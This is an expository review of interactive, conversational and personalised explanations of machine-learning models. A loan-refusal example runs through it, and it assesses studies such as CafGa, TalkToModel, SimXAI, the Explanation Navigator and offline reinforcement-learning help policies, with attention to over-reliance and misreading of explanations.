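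Chromik let 16 people explore SHAPRap for 10 to 15 minutes, then asked them to predict the model's output for six loan requests, a test known as forward simulation. Eleven felt that they understood at least which features mattered, but only six of those scored above the average for random guessing. Six of the 16 scored below it. Participants found the interface overwhelming at first. The study had no static version for comparison, so it can't show whether sorting and hovering helped.

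Panigrahi and colleagues compared static explanations of bird photographs with versions that let participants control the display. In one version, participants could use a slider to hide the less important parts of the explanation. In another, hovering over a part of the bird showed its name, and hovering over a concept such as "wing" marked its position in the image. Eighteen of the 24 participants liked the hover labels, and 12 said that the slider made the explanations less overwhelming. By contrast, 12 found editing the bird overwhelming because the explanation changed along with the picture.

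Participants preferred the hover labels to both the static version and the editing menus, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. According to supplementary material from Panigrahi (2025), the researchers used only photographs that the classifier had identified correctly with a confidence above 0.99. The study therefore can't show whether any of the controls would help someone notice a wrong identification.

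Display controls seem to have helped people find mistakes in another kind of explanation, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 125 undergraduates who checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Most of the solutions contained a planted error. One group read plain text. The other groups used playback buttons to go through the solution as highlighted text, lines of code or a diagram with arrows between quantities.

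Students with plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% to 85.6% in the interactive groups. This is weak evidence, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any group. Finding the step with the error is a better test, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually fail. Students with plain text found that step 66.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% for highlighted text, 80.1% for code and 85.2% for the diagram.

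The gap of 13 to 19 percentage points is large, but playback may not have caused it, because the interactive versions also added colours, a summary of the problem and a layout that kept the question beside the solution. Zhou and colleagues claim in their abstract that interactive versions led to faster answers, but none was significantly faster than plain text. They also print the same test statistic for accuracy, error-finding and time, so at least some of those figures are probably misprints. Finding a mistake in written reasoning also does not show whether the model reached its answer that way.

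### Changing how the software computes the explanation

Some settings of an explanation method have no single correct value. For LIME, someone has to choose the pieces to switch on and off, the number of altered copies, and the kernel width, which determines how much more distant copies count. Knab and colleagues point out that improving one property of LIME can worsen another. For example, focusing more closely on the case can make the method slower.

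In the loan model, LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel width. With a very wide kernel, all eight copies count equally, and the coefficients are −17.5 for debt and −7.5 for late payments, the same as the Shapley shares. With a very narrow kernel, almost all the weight falls on the applicant and the three copies that each replace one of her values, and the coefficients approach −20 and −10. A lender could therefore make late payments seem less serious by widening the kernel.

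The choice is partly a matter of taste, but the software can also compare each version with the model. The narrow version gives the correct score for the applicant as she is, and after any one of her values is replaced with the reference applicant's. The wide version puts her own score at 41.25 instead of 40. The narrow version is therefore better for someone who wants to know what one change would do.

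Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, built a similar check into a tool for explaining the answers of language models. Users choose which words belong together, and the software then scores each group of words. The procedure has four steps:

1. The user enters a text and a question for the model, and specifies which answer to explain, such as any reply containing "no".
2. The software divides the text into words, sentences or paragraphs. The user can then select a phrase with the mouse to separate it from the rest.
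3. The software deletes different combinations of groups and asks the model for ten replies to each shortened text. The share of replies that match the chosen answer serves as the prediction. A weighted regression, the same kind that SHAP uses, turns these predictions into an estimated Shapley value for each group.
4. The software colours the text and draws two curves to check the result. For the deletion curve, it removes the groups with the highest scores first, so the prediction should quickly move away from the original. For the insertion curve, it starts with none of the groups and adds the highest-scoring ones first, so the prediction should quickly return.

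In an example from Boyle and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did not recommend a restaurant to a customer. When the user divided the text into sentences, the two with the highest scores were about the restaurant's steak tartare and the customer's dislike of raw meat. These scores didn't show whether the output was affected by steak tartare being the only dish on the menu, so the user separated that phrase from the rest of its sentence and ran the analysis again. The phrase received a high score, and the fidelity measured from the curves rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

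Grouping can help with the loan too. If the applicant combines debt and late payments into one group, its share is −25 whether it comes before or after income. She no longer sees an arbitrary split of the 5 points from the interaction. But she can't tell which of the two would be easier to fix, so this grouping would suit an auditor better than an applicant.

Boyle and colleagues had ten people create explanations with CafGa, then asked four machine-learning specialists to compare them with explanations from two automatic methods. The specialists found the human-made version most helpful in 64% of comparisons, and the automatic ones in 28% and 8%. They may have preferred it only because its pieces made sense to a human reader, as with the neat outlines in DSEG-LIME. People new to machine learning rated CafGa 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use, while those with experience rated it 5.0.

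Users of a tool like this can keep regrouping the words until the highlights look right. The curves are supposed to guard against that, but Boyle and colleagues concede that the check is partly circular, because both the scores and the curves come from deleting pieces of text. A lender can be even more selective by changing the reference applicant. For instance, comparing the refused applicant with her neighbour attributes the refusal entirely to her late payments.

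The lender should therefore fix the default settings before looking at any case, and the software should record every setting that someone tries. The software can also show how much the result depends on the settings, for example by giving debt a range of −17.5 to −20 instead of a single number. An auditor should ask for the record of settings as well as the final explanation.

### What the software should guard against

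What-if tools accept combinations of values that no real person has. The loan formula works for any input, but a model trained on data may give arbitrary answers for people unlike those in the data. Liu and colleagues trained models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the dataset, and the models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on younger defendants. With such a model, an age slider that went down to 18 would give users these less accurate predictions without any warning.

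Limiting each slider to the values in the data would prevent the most obvious errors, but it wouldn't catch unlikely combinations, such as an age of 20 with 15 years of work experience. The software can display a warning when it finds very few similar past cases. A warning is better than a block because an auditor may have reasons to test strange inputs. If two features usually change together, the software can also offer to change both. For the applicant who plans to sell her car to pay off debt, a question such as "Would this affect your income?" might be enough.

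People may also use the controls only to confirm what they already believe. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that someone could keep editing a picture until the explanation matches their expectations. The fixation on age and race that Liu and colleagues found is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. If people suspect that age matters, they will probably try that slider first. Any change in the prediction will then seem to prove them right, even if a feature they never tried would have changed it much more.

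An applicant who is convinced that her income is the problem might try incomes of 50, 60 and 80 thousand, then give up. The software could list the features she hasn't tried, with the largest effect a realistic change in each could have on her score. It could also ask her to guess the new score before showing it, so that a wrong guess draws her attention to the mistaken belief. None of these studies tested either idea, so a designer who adopts one should check that it works.

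Every control also takes time and effort to use. Four extra minutes are worthwhile for an applicant deciding whether to use her savings to pay off 10 thousand of debt, but they add up for a loan officer with 30 files to get through. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend a static opening view that is useful on its own, and few enough options for people to try them all.

For the applicant, that view could be her letter, followed by a debt slider that shows the pass mark and a button that opens the other two controls. The loan officer needs all three controls from the start, along with the list of past edits. Neither has much use for computation settings such as kernel width, so the lender can keep those for developers and auditors.

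## Answering follow-up questions in conversation

A slider helps the refused applicant only if she thinks of moving it. In a conversation, she can ask "would a higher income help?" The conversational explainer then has to interpret her question, choose an explanation method, run it on the real model and put the result into words.

### TalkToModel turns questions into commands

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduces an early system that did all this for models that work on tables. TalkToModel translates each question into a command in a small programming language. Commands can select cases, change a feature, request a prediction, rank features or search for counterfactuals, and the software can combine them. The applicant's question might become a command to take her record, raise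 the income by 10 thousand and predict again.

A language model translates each question into a command. The software generates 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands from the dataset's feature names and trains the model on them. It also blocks any token that would break the grammar of the command language, so every command will run, though it may be the wrong one. On questions that crowd workers had reworded, the best version produced exactly the right command between 63.5% and 76.8% of the time, depending on the dataset. When a question needed a combination of operations missing from the training pairs, accuracy fell to between 24.1% and 51.2%.

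If someone asks which features mattered, TalkToModel runs SHAP and four versions of LIME with different kernel widths, then keeps the most faithful ranking. To compare them, it adds small random amounts $\epsilon_n$ to the features a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{Fudge}(f,x,m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|$$

Here $m$ has a 1 for each feature that gets noise and a 0 for the rest. The software adds up the results for the top feature, the top two and so on, up to half of the features, and picks the method with the highest total. This check only compares methods that answer the same question, so it can't show that the applicant needs a response curve instead of a ranking. That choice depends entirely on the translation.

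TalkToModel fills in templates to write its replies, because Slack and colleagues didn't want a language model inventing content. They tested it with 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate training in machine learning, who answered questions about a diabetes model using TalkToModel and using a dashboard of charts. Of the questions each group completed, the healthcare workers got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard, and the machine-learning group got 100% and 62.5%. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

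Much of the benefit came from not having to search for the right chart. Nearly half of the mistakes people made with the dashboard were on two questions that took several steps to answer. People were mostly looking up facts, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient, so the test doesn't show whether they understood what "mattered more" meant.

### Giving a language model tools

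Newer systems use a tool-calling language model, which receives a list of functions with a description of what each does and which inputs it needs. When a user asks a question, the model chooses a function and supplies the inputs. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to write the reply. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design to explain language models themselves.

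In *SimXAI*, Van Bach Nguyen (not the Nguyen who compared nearest examples with heat maps), Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 11 functions based on the question bank of Liao and colleagues. If a question lacks an input, SimXAI looks for it earlier in the conversation, and asks the user for it if it isn't there.

To test the design, the researchers replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel with SimXAI and kept the same explanation methods. Thirty laypeople used both versions, answering 92.1% of the questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original. They took 5.8 minutes with SimXAI, compared with 7.4 with the original. The original did much worse than in its own study, but that study left out the questions people gave up on. Some of the new questions also required several turns of conversation, which the older system handles poorly.

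Follow-up questions are hard to interpret because people leave things out. Suppose the applicant asks what she would score with an income of 34 thousand, then adds, "And with a debt of 40?" If she means both changes together, she would score 49 and the lender would refuse her. If she means only the new debt, she would score 55 and get the loan. The reply should therefore state the inputs behind the score, so that she can notice a misunderstanding.

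A language model could also answer her question about income without running the lender's model. It would probably tell her that a higher income helps, because it usually does. But the three lenders described earlier would all show her the same bars, and the only way to find out what a raise would do is to run her own lender's model.

Even then, 6.4% and 8.5% of SimXAI's replies in two small test sets were not fully supported by what the function had returned. SimXAI also lets the language model answer from its own knowledge when the model decides that no function is needed. That is reasonable for a question such as "what counts as a late payment?" if the lender has supplied the definition. For any question about a score, the lender should require a function call and print the returned number beside the text.

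### More explanations did not correct misreadings

A correct answer to a follow-up question may not correct a mistake the person has already made. In the interviews by Xuan and colleagues, nine people had already drawn conclusions about Alex's credit score that the explanations didn't support. The researchers then tried two ways of correcting those conclusions.

One was a dashboard that showed the SHAP chart, the counterfactual and the response curves on the same screen. Together they contained the answers to all four questions, but participants often chose one favourite and used it for several questions. One person had judged importance from the curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and concluded that the curves did show importance. Another couldn't understand the SHAP chart and kept using the curves.

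The loan applicant could easily be misled in the same way. Debt comes first in both her bars and her curves, so they seem to agree, although they rank her other two features differently.

The other attempt was an ordinary chatbot, which matched each question to an explanation method, ran it and displayed the result. Participants picked one explanation to examine, asked the chatbot questions, and then said again which questions that explanation could answer. One person read about the SHAP chart but still believed the features changed in a counterfactual were the most important ones. Another was confused because a chart of importance across all applicants ranked the features differently from Alex's chart. The chatbot had not explained why the two charts could differ.

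Xuan and colleagues connect this with research on how people give up misconceptions. Correct information alone often isn't enough. People do better when someone tells them that a belief is wrong, explains why, and gives them something to replace it.

### Explaining the limit before answering

They built the Explanation Navigator on this principle. It keeps track of the explanation on the screen and handles each question in four steps:

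1. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It compares this with a prepared description of the current explanation, which covers its purpose, how the software produces it and what nobody can infer from it.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the reply says so and gives the reason.
4. The software runs a method that can answer, and shows the result while the original explanation stays visible.

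With the prepared descriptions, the language model doesn't have to infer the limits of each method. If the current explanation contains the answer, the Navigator skips the last two steps and answers from that explanation.

Suppose the refused applicant is looking at her bars and asks whether a higher income would help. She wants to know how her score would respond to a change. The description of the bar chart says that it compares her with a reference applicant and doesn't show the effect of changes, so the question is out of scope. The software runs the loan model on copies of her application with higher incomes. Each one scores 40. With her income curve beside the bars, the reply could be:

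> A higher income would not get you the loan. The curve shows that you would still score 40 with an income of 50, 60 or 100 thousand and everything else the same. Your income bar doesn't show what would happen if you earned more, because it only compares your 42 thousand with the 30 thousand of an application that scored 55.

An ordinary chatbot might show her only the curve. She would learn the truth about income, but she could still misread the debt bar as 17.5 points she could regain. Once she knows why she can't use the income bar to answer her question, she has a reason to ask about debt as well.

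### What people remembered without the chatbot

The online experiment involved 316 people in six groups. Three groups saw SHAP bars and three saw response curves. For each kind of chart, one group had only the chart and a short note about it. A second could ask questions of a restricted version of the Navigator chatbot, which explained the chart's limits but didn't supply a second explanation. The third used the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

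Everyone then took a test on two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four of the ten questions could be answered from the chart. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Chart only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP bars, within scope | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| SHAP bars, out of scope | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
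| Response curves, out of scope | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

For response curves, the full version raised accuracy on within-scope questions by 13.4 percentage points over the chart alone. Xuan and colleagues also report averages over all ten questions, but two of the averages for the SHAP bars don't match the separate results, so the separate results are safer to rely on.

People who had only the bars scored about as well on out-of-scope questions as random guessing, which would get roughly 28% right. Explaining the limits helped, and adding an explanation that could answer the questions helped further. The groups with the full Navigator hadn't just learnt to choose "cannot tell" every time, because that would have lowered their within-scope scores. They didn't have the chatbot during the test, so they must have remembered something about how to read the chart.

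The second explanation also affected how people rated the first. When a chatbot told people only about the limits of the SHAP bars they saw, they rated the bars less detailed than people with no chatbot did. The ratings recovered among people who had the full Navigator. A lender that tells people what a chart can't show should therefore also give them another way to find it out.

One weakness of the experiment is that chatbot users got an exercise that people with only the chart did not. They were told to look for what the chart could and couldn't show, and were given suggested questions about its limits. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people with only the chart. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra practice, which a printed lesson might also provide. Comparing the two chatbot groups avoids most of this problem, since both had the exercise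 and spent similar amounts of time. The full version still did better, by 16 points for the bars and 26 for the curves.

The experiment also didn't include the ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that it fails to correct misreadings comes from only nine interviews. Participants took the test immediately after the practice, and nobody measured what they remembered a week later. Even with the full Navigator, they missed more than a third of the out-of-scope questions. In a check of 100 user questions, the language model chose the right function for 83. An applicant who gets the wrong chart may trust it more because the reply has just explained why her first chart was unsuitable.

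### Conversation can make people follow wrong advice

The Navigator study tested whether people could read an explanation. A loan officer also has to decide whether to follow the model, and conversation may harm that decision. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured over-reliance, or following a model's advice when it is wrong. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications. For each application, they made a decision, saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision.

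One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also look at five kinds of explanation, through a dashboard or one of three chatbots. Two chatbots used buttons and menus, and one of these also referred to the features people had named as reasons for their own decision. The third used GPT-4 and let people type whatever they liked.

| Help with the advice | Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the advice was right | Final accuracy | Minutes spent |
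|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 |
| Chatbot with buttons and the person's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 |

Most of the fall in the first column of percentages occurred with any kind of explanation, including the dashboard. The GPT-4 chatbot lowered the figure significantly further than the dashboard did, but the button chatbots didn't differ significantly from the dashboard. This suggests that free-form, fluent replies are a greater danger than conversation in general. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups, even though people with the GPT-4 chatbot spent nearly three times as long as those with no explanation.

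He and colleagues suspect that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. They compared the three features each person named as most important to their decision with the model's SHAP ranking. Among the groups that received explanations, the GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking least. This measure is imperfect, because someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would also score low. But the same group was the most likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice, so some of them may have accepted the model's conclusions without taking in its reasons.

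The result also weakens the case for a common safeguard, having people commit to a decision before they see the advice. Everyone in this study did so, as the earlier discussion of written explanations recommended for doctors, but it didn't prevent over-reliance. Reminding people of their own reasons didn't significantly help either. Asking for a decision first may still be better than showing the advice first.

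Other experiments are more favourable, though they measure different things. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) found that people understood a model better when they could ask questions than when they read a static report. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), a human expert posed as the chatbot and answered questions about LIME and heat maps. People's understanding and their trust in the explanations both improved.

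Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the expert with a language model trained on artificial conversations from which a filter had removed statements that seemed false. Sixty people tried to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers from explanations of their predictions. Those who chatted with the trained model improved more than those who chatted with the untrained version or spent 15 minutes rereading the material. They also came to trust the explanations more. That trust was mostly deserved, because the researchers had chosen images on which the better classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations. In practice, a sensible-looking explanation may accompany a wrong prediction, and the study didn't test whether people would notice. It was also small, with five people in each group for each explanation method.

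Higher trust is therefore weak evidence in a chatbot's favour. Even one-way text can raise it, as Truss and Schmitt (2026) found when they added generated explanations to charts in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* Nobody has yet tested whether the Navigator's warnings about scope reduce over-reliance. They might not, because a person can know exactly what a bar chart shows and still accept a bad recommendation.

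This is less of a risk for the applicant than for the loan officer, because the applicant only needs to know what the lender's model will do. A chatbot that runs the model for every answer and explains the limits of her bars would suit her well. The officer's version also needs to give reasons to doubt the model. TalkToModel already has a command that looks for patterns in a model's errors, and a lender could run it automatically whenever an officer opens a case. If the model has often been wrong about applicants with high debts and few late payments, the officer should see that before starting a conversation about the next such applicant.

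## Adapting the explanation to the person

The applicant and the loan officer already need different chatbots, but a lender could go further and adapt the explanation to each individual. Conversation does some of this by itself, since people ask about whatever they don't understand, but someone has to adapt a letter or a chart in advance. The lender could base the changes on any of these:

| Basis | What someone must measure | What changes | How the system decides |
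|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Whether the reader is an applicant, an officer or an auditor | Which questions the explanation answers | A fixed rule for each role |
| Stable trait | Expertise, reading skill, familiarity with charts or need for cognition | Length, format, and whether it opens by itself | A cut-off on a test score |
| Stated preference | What the person asks for | Order, format and detail | It follows the request |
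| Existing beliefs | Which features the person thinks matter | Which features stand out | A small model predicts from a few marked examples |
| Observed behaviour | Past decisions, and how often the person followed wrong advice | The kind of help and its timing | A rule learnt from earlier results |

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys hard thinking.

### One refusal, three versions

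Role is the easiest basis to use, because the lender already knows it. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, mention a study of software for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred a less detailed explanation and clinicians a more detailed one. In the loan case, the roles differ in the questions people ask as well as in the detail they want. The applicant's version could read:

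> Your application scored 40, and approval takes 50. With a debt of 40 thousand you would have got the loan, as long as your income was at least 35 thousand. You would also have got it with one late payment instead of two, so please check that our record is right. A higher income would not have changed your score.

The officer has to confirm the refusal or overrule it:

> The model refused her application, scoring it 10 points below the pass mark. Compared with an applicant who scored 55, her debt lowers her score by 17.5 points, her late payments lower it by 7.5, and her income raises it by 10. The late payments are worth checking before confirming the refusal, because one fewer would mean approval. The model refuses everyone with a debt above 40 thousand and two late payments, so we have little evidence of how such people repay.

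The last sentence gives the officer a reason for doubt that the shares can't provide. Unless officers have overruled the model before, the lender has never lent to anyone like her.

The auditor needs enough detail to repeat the calculation:

> The applicant's inputs are 42, 50 and 2, and the score is 40 against a pass mark of 50. The Shapley values are exact and use one reference applicant (30, 30, 1; score 55) as the baseline. Late payments account for the whole difference in score between this applicant and an approved neighbour (60, 50, 0; score 60). The model refuses anyone with a debt above 40 and at least two late payments, whatever their income. The model version, the scores of all eight mixed applicants, and the texts sent to the applicant and the officer are attached.

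The software should write all three versions from one record of model runs, so that they can't contradict each other. The auditor also gets the other two versions to check what the lender told people.

### A trait matters only if it changes which form works best

Adapting to traits is harder to justify. Let $u(a,t)$ be the average test score of people of type $t$ who see form $a$, and let $p_t$ be the proportion of people of that type. The most a designer can gain by matching forms to types is

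$$\sum_t p_t \max_a u(a,t) \;-\; \max_a \sum_t p_t\, u(a,t)$$

The gain from matching is the average score when everyone gets their own best form, minus the average when everyone gets the single form that does best overall. Suppose half of all readers are used to charts and score 80% with a chart and 70% with text, while the other half score 60% and 50%. Readers used to charts score 20 points higher with either form, but matching gains nothing because the chart is better for both groups. If the second group instead scored 60% with a chart and 70% with text, either form alone would average 70% and matching would average 75%. A questionnaire that put a quarter of readers in the wrong group would cut that gain from 5 points to 2.5.

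Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, looked for traits that predict understanding. Their 149 participants spent 20 minutes checking a model that flagged abusive comments, with LIME's word weights as explanations, then took a test worth 15 points. Neither gender nor previous experience with AI predicted scores. Age and the personality traits together explained about 11% of the variation in scores, but only age and openness to new ideas were significant predictors. Someone 20 years older scored about 1.1 points lower on average, and each extra point on the seven-point openness scale was associated with a score about half a point lower.

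Nimmo and colleagues conclude that researchers should question personalisation based on fine distinctions between people's traits. Their result makes it less likely that traits matter much, but all participants saw the same kind of explanation, so the researchers could not tell whether some people would have done better with another kind. Most participants also had little experience with AI, so there were few experts to compare with novices.

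*Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of explanation in a system that recommends videos and Wikipedia articles to students, based on concepts they have marked as unclear. One version explained the recommendations with colours, word clouds and bar charts, and the other gave the same information in template sentences. All 54 participants tried both. They reported more trust and satisfaction with the visual version, and about the same control and transparency with each.

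A few traits changed the size of that advantage. Conscientious people, for example, gained more trust and satisfaction from the visual version. But the visual version suited most users whatever their traits, so by the formula above there was little to gain from matching versions to users. In the chart experiments by Collaris and colleagues, readers' traits also made little difference.

Ain and colleagues measured all four outcomes with questionnaires, but people can prefer explanations that help them less. They cite a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which users preferred visual explanations but laypeople performed better with text.

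Preferences seem to vary between people. Meza Martínez (2023), in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, describes three rounds of redesigning the displays of LIME, SHAP, anchors and DiCE with users, followed by a laboratory experiment with eye-tracking and interviews. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Designing Local Model-agnostic Explanation Representations*, users did not necessarily prefer the simple explanations, and gender and experience with AI strongly influenced what they liked. Users also found some explanations useful only in certain situations. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that every applicant wants the shortest letter. A button for more detail would let applicants choose without the lender having to profile them.

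### Students who don't open explanations

The best case for adapting to traits comes from a tutoring system that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems. The system predicts when a student is learning little and gives a hint, such as using the reset button less often. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) added pages that explain why the student got the hint and how the software chose it. The 24 students who opened an explanation achieved an average of 49% of their possible improvement between two tests, compared with 45% for 17 students who had only the hints. The difference was not significant.

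Several traits seemed to matter, though. Students with a low need for cognition spent less time looking at the explanations. Those low in conscientiousness learnt more with explanations than without, while conscientious students learnt less. Good readers found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, and weaker readers found them more confusing.

The learning result is uncertain. The researchers tested several traits one at a time in small groups, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also left out six students who never opened an explanation and who may have differed from the rest in ways that affect learning.

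In a follow-up study, Bahel and colleagues adapted explanations for students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness, who might benefit from explanations but tend not to read them. The adapted version opened the first page of the explanation beside each hint. If a student closed it within 27 seconds, a box explained why reading on was worthwhile and asked whether they still wanted to close it. The study compared 20 students who used this version with 16 who had to click to see the explanations. Excluding outliers and students with missing eye-tracking data, the first group (16 students) looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, and the second (14 students) for 6.6 seconds. Learning gains, also excluding outliers, averaged 0.7 with the adapted version and 0.2 without it. The box probably contributed little, since seven of the ten students who saw it dismissed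 it.

That is a very large effect for so few students, and reading time alone may not explain it, because two students in the comparison group read for an exceptionally long time but learnt very little. Because all the participants were low in both traits, the study supports opening explanations automatically for such students, but it can't show that other students need something different. A lender could show every applicant her debt curve without waiting for a click.

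### Selecting what the person would find relevant

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts explanations to a person's beliefs instead of her traits. Its method imitates the selectiveness that Miller found in everyday explanations. It can select features that the person considers relevant, that would surprise her, or that she can change. Lai and colleagues suggest relevant features for loan officers and changeable features for refused loan applicants.

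They tested the method on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with LIME's ten most important words highlighted in each review. It has four steps:

1. The software picks ten reviews whose important words also occur in many others.
2. The person marks the words that matter for judging those reviews, either by listing them or by agreeing or disagreeing with each highlighted word.
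3. A small model learns to predict which other words the person would mark. It represents each word as a list of 100 numbers $v$, in which words with similar uses have similar numbers, and estimates the probability that the person finds the word relevant as $1/(1+e^{-(b+w\cdot v)})$. The marks determine $b$ and $w$, with randomly chosen unmarked words serving as irrelevant examples.
4. For each new review, the software greys out the highlighted words that the person would probably consider irrelevant.

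Hiding those words would make the display simpler still, but the reader would no longer know that the classifier had used them.

In the first experiment, 118 people saw either ordinary explanations or ones selected using their own input about which words were relevant. Selection made people feel that they understood the model better and that it was more useful, but it didn't significantly improve their judgements, and they found the procedure more demanding. People asked to list words gave 11 on average, while those who responded to highlighted words marked 52 as relevant.

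The second experiment, with 161 new people, pooled the marks from the first and used one selection model for everyone. On randomly chosen reviews, people's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%. They agreed with 31.5% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 44.4% when they saw ordinary explanations. The researchers had deliberately made half the predictions wrong. If people behaved the same way at the model's usual accuracy of 85.2%, their own accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%, a smaller but still useful gain.

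The best result for selective explanations came from adapting to people in general. This doesn't show that individual marks are worse, because the first experiment used a fixed set of 20 reviews, and the pooled version didn't help on that set either.

The improvement probably came from people's reliable knowledge of the words, since nearly everyone knows that "masterpiece" is praise and that "this" is uninformative. When the model was wrong, greying out words based on people's marks raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. The method may work less well for loan decisions, because loan officers' beliefs about who repays are much less reliable, and a filter based on them could grey out the right evidence.

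### Changing only the order

A designer can avoid that risk by keeping every fact and changing only the order. Munduku (2026) tested this in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, using explanations of recommendations with 122 people. Participants first wrote their interpretations of four situations, each with six kinds of information, such as price, travel and availability. Software then estimated which kinds each person emphasised and which they mentioned in the same sentence. It ordered the six sentences of a new explanation by that emphasis, then moved sentences so that the two kinds the person most often mentioned together were adjacent.

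| Basis for the order | Correct answers about the content |
|---|---|
| The person's own earlier writing | 86.5% |
| Another participant's writing | 66.0% |
| The average of the other participants | 63.9% |
| A language model given the person's profile | 73.0% |

A 20-point gain from a change in order alone is surprising, and other researchers should replicate the study before anyone relies on it. The order had no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendation, so it seems to have informed them without making them more compliant.

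Selecting content according to people's interests has worked less well. Conati and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tintarev and Masthoff in which explanations mentioned only the attributes that most interested each person. Users were more satisfied with these explanations, but Munduku reports that personalisation made their decisions worse.

### Learning when to show which kind of help

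The lender can also vary the kind of help a loan officer gets. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had software learn a policy, a rule that chooses the help for each situation. They first had 142 people make a series of decisions about exercise prescriptions, each with one of four kinds of help chosen at random, including an explanation without a recommendation and help that appeared only on request.

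The software described each situation by a state $s$, which covered the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition, among other things. It then used a method called Q-learning to estimate the value of giving help $a$ in that state:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, such as 1 for a correct decision, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. The policy picks the help with the highest value. Because the software learns from recorded decisions, it doesn't have to experiment on new users.

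Suppose a loan officer gets 80% of cases right when shown a recommendation and 75% when shown only an explanation. The officer learns more from the explanation, and so gets the next case right 80% of the time instead of 70%. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and only these two cases, the recommendation is worth 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 1.43 and the explanation 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 1.47. The policy would withhold the recommendation, although showing it would be better for the present case.

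Buçinca and colleagues tested their policies in experiments with 316 and 964 people. Policies that rewarded accuracy led to significantly more accurate decisions than any other type of support, for people with both high and low need for cognition. Policies that rewarded learning led to more learning than the accuracy policies only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. In the recorded decisions, these people also rarely asked for help when it was available only on request, much like the students who didn't open explanations.

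The accuracy results are the strongest evidence here for adapting help automatically. Some of the benefit may have come from responding to the AI's uncertainty, which requires no knowledge of the person. The method also needs a lot of data. Two levels of uncertainty, two levels of need for cognition and four kinds of help already make 16 combinations, and a lender with ten loan officers would struggle to collect enough data on each one.

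Observing how often a person over-relies on the AI may be a better guide to adapting explanations than testing their personality. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), each person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout the study but was only marginally related to personality traits. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures this rate using only cases where the person's first decision differs from the AI's. Suppose an officer initially disagrees with the model on 20 cases, of which the model gets 12 right and 8 wrong. If the officer switches to the model's answer on 9 of the 12 it got right and 6 of the 8 it got wrong, the rate of over-reliance is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and under-reliance is 3 out of 12, or 25%.

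A loan officer like this might do better with an explanation and no recommendation. The lender would have to test this on old cases, because it takes years to learn whether a new borrower repays.

### What can go wrong

A policy learns to do whatever its designer rewards. If a lender rewarded fewer appeals, the policy might learn to leave out the sentence that asks the applicant to check her late payments, because it could lead her to appeal. A satisfaction survey might not reveal the problem. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which studies personalised AI advice, argues for measuring people's decisions separately from their opinions of the AI, because the two don't always change together. The lender should therefore reward the policy when applicants correctly answer questions about the decision, and check whether applicants with a mistake in their records find it.

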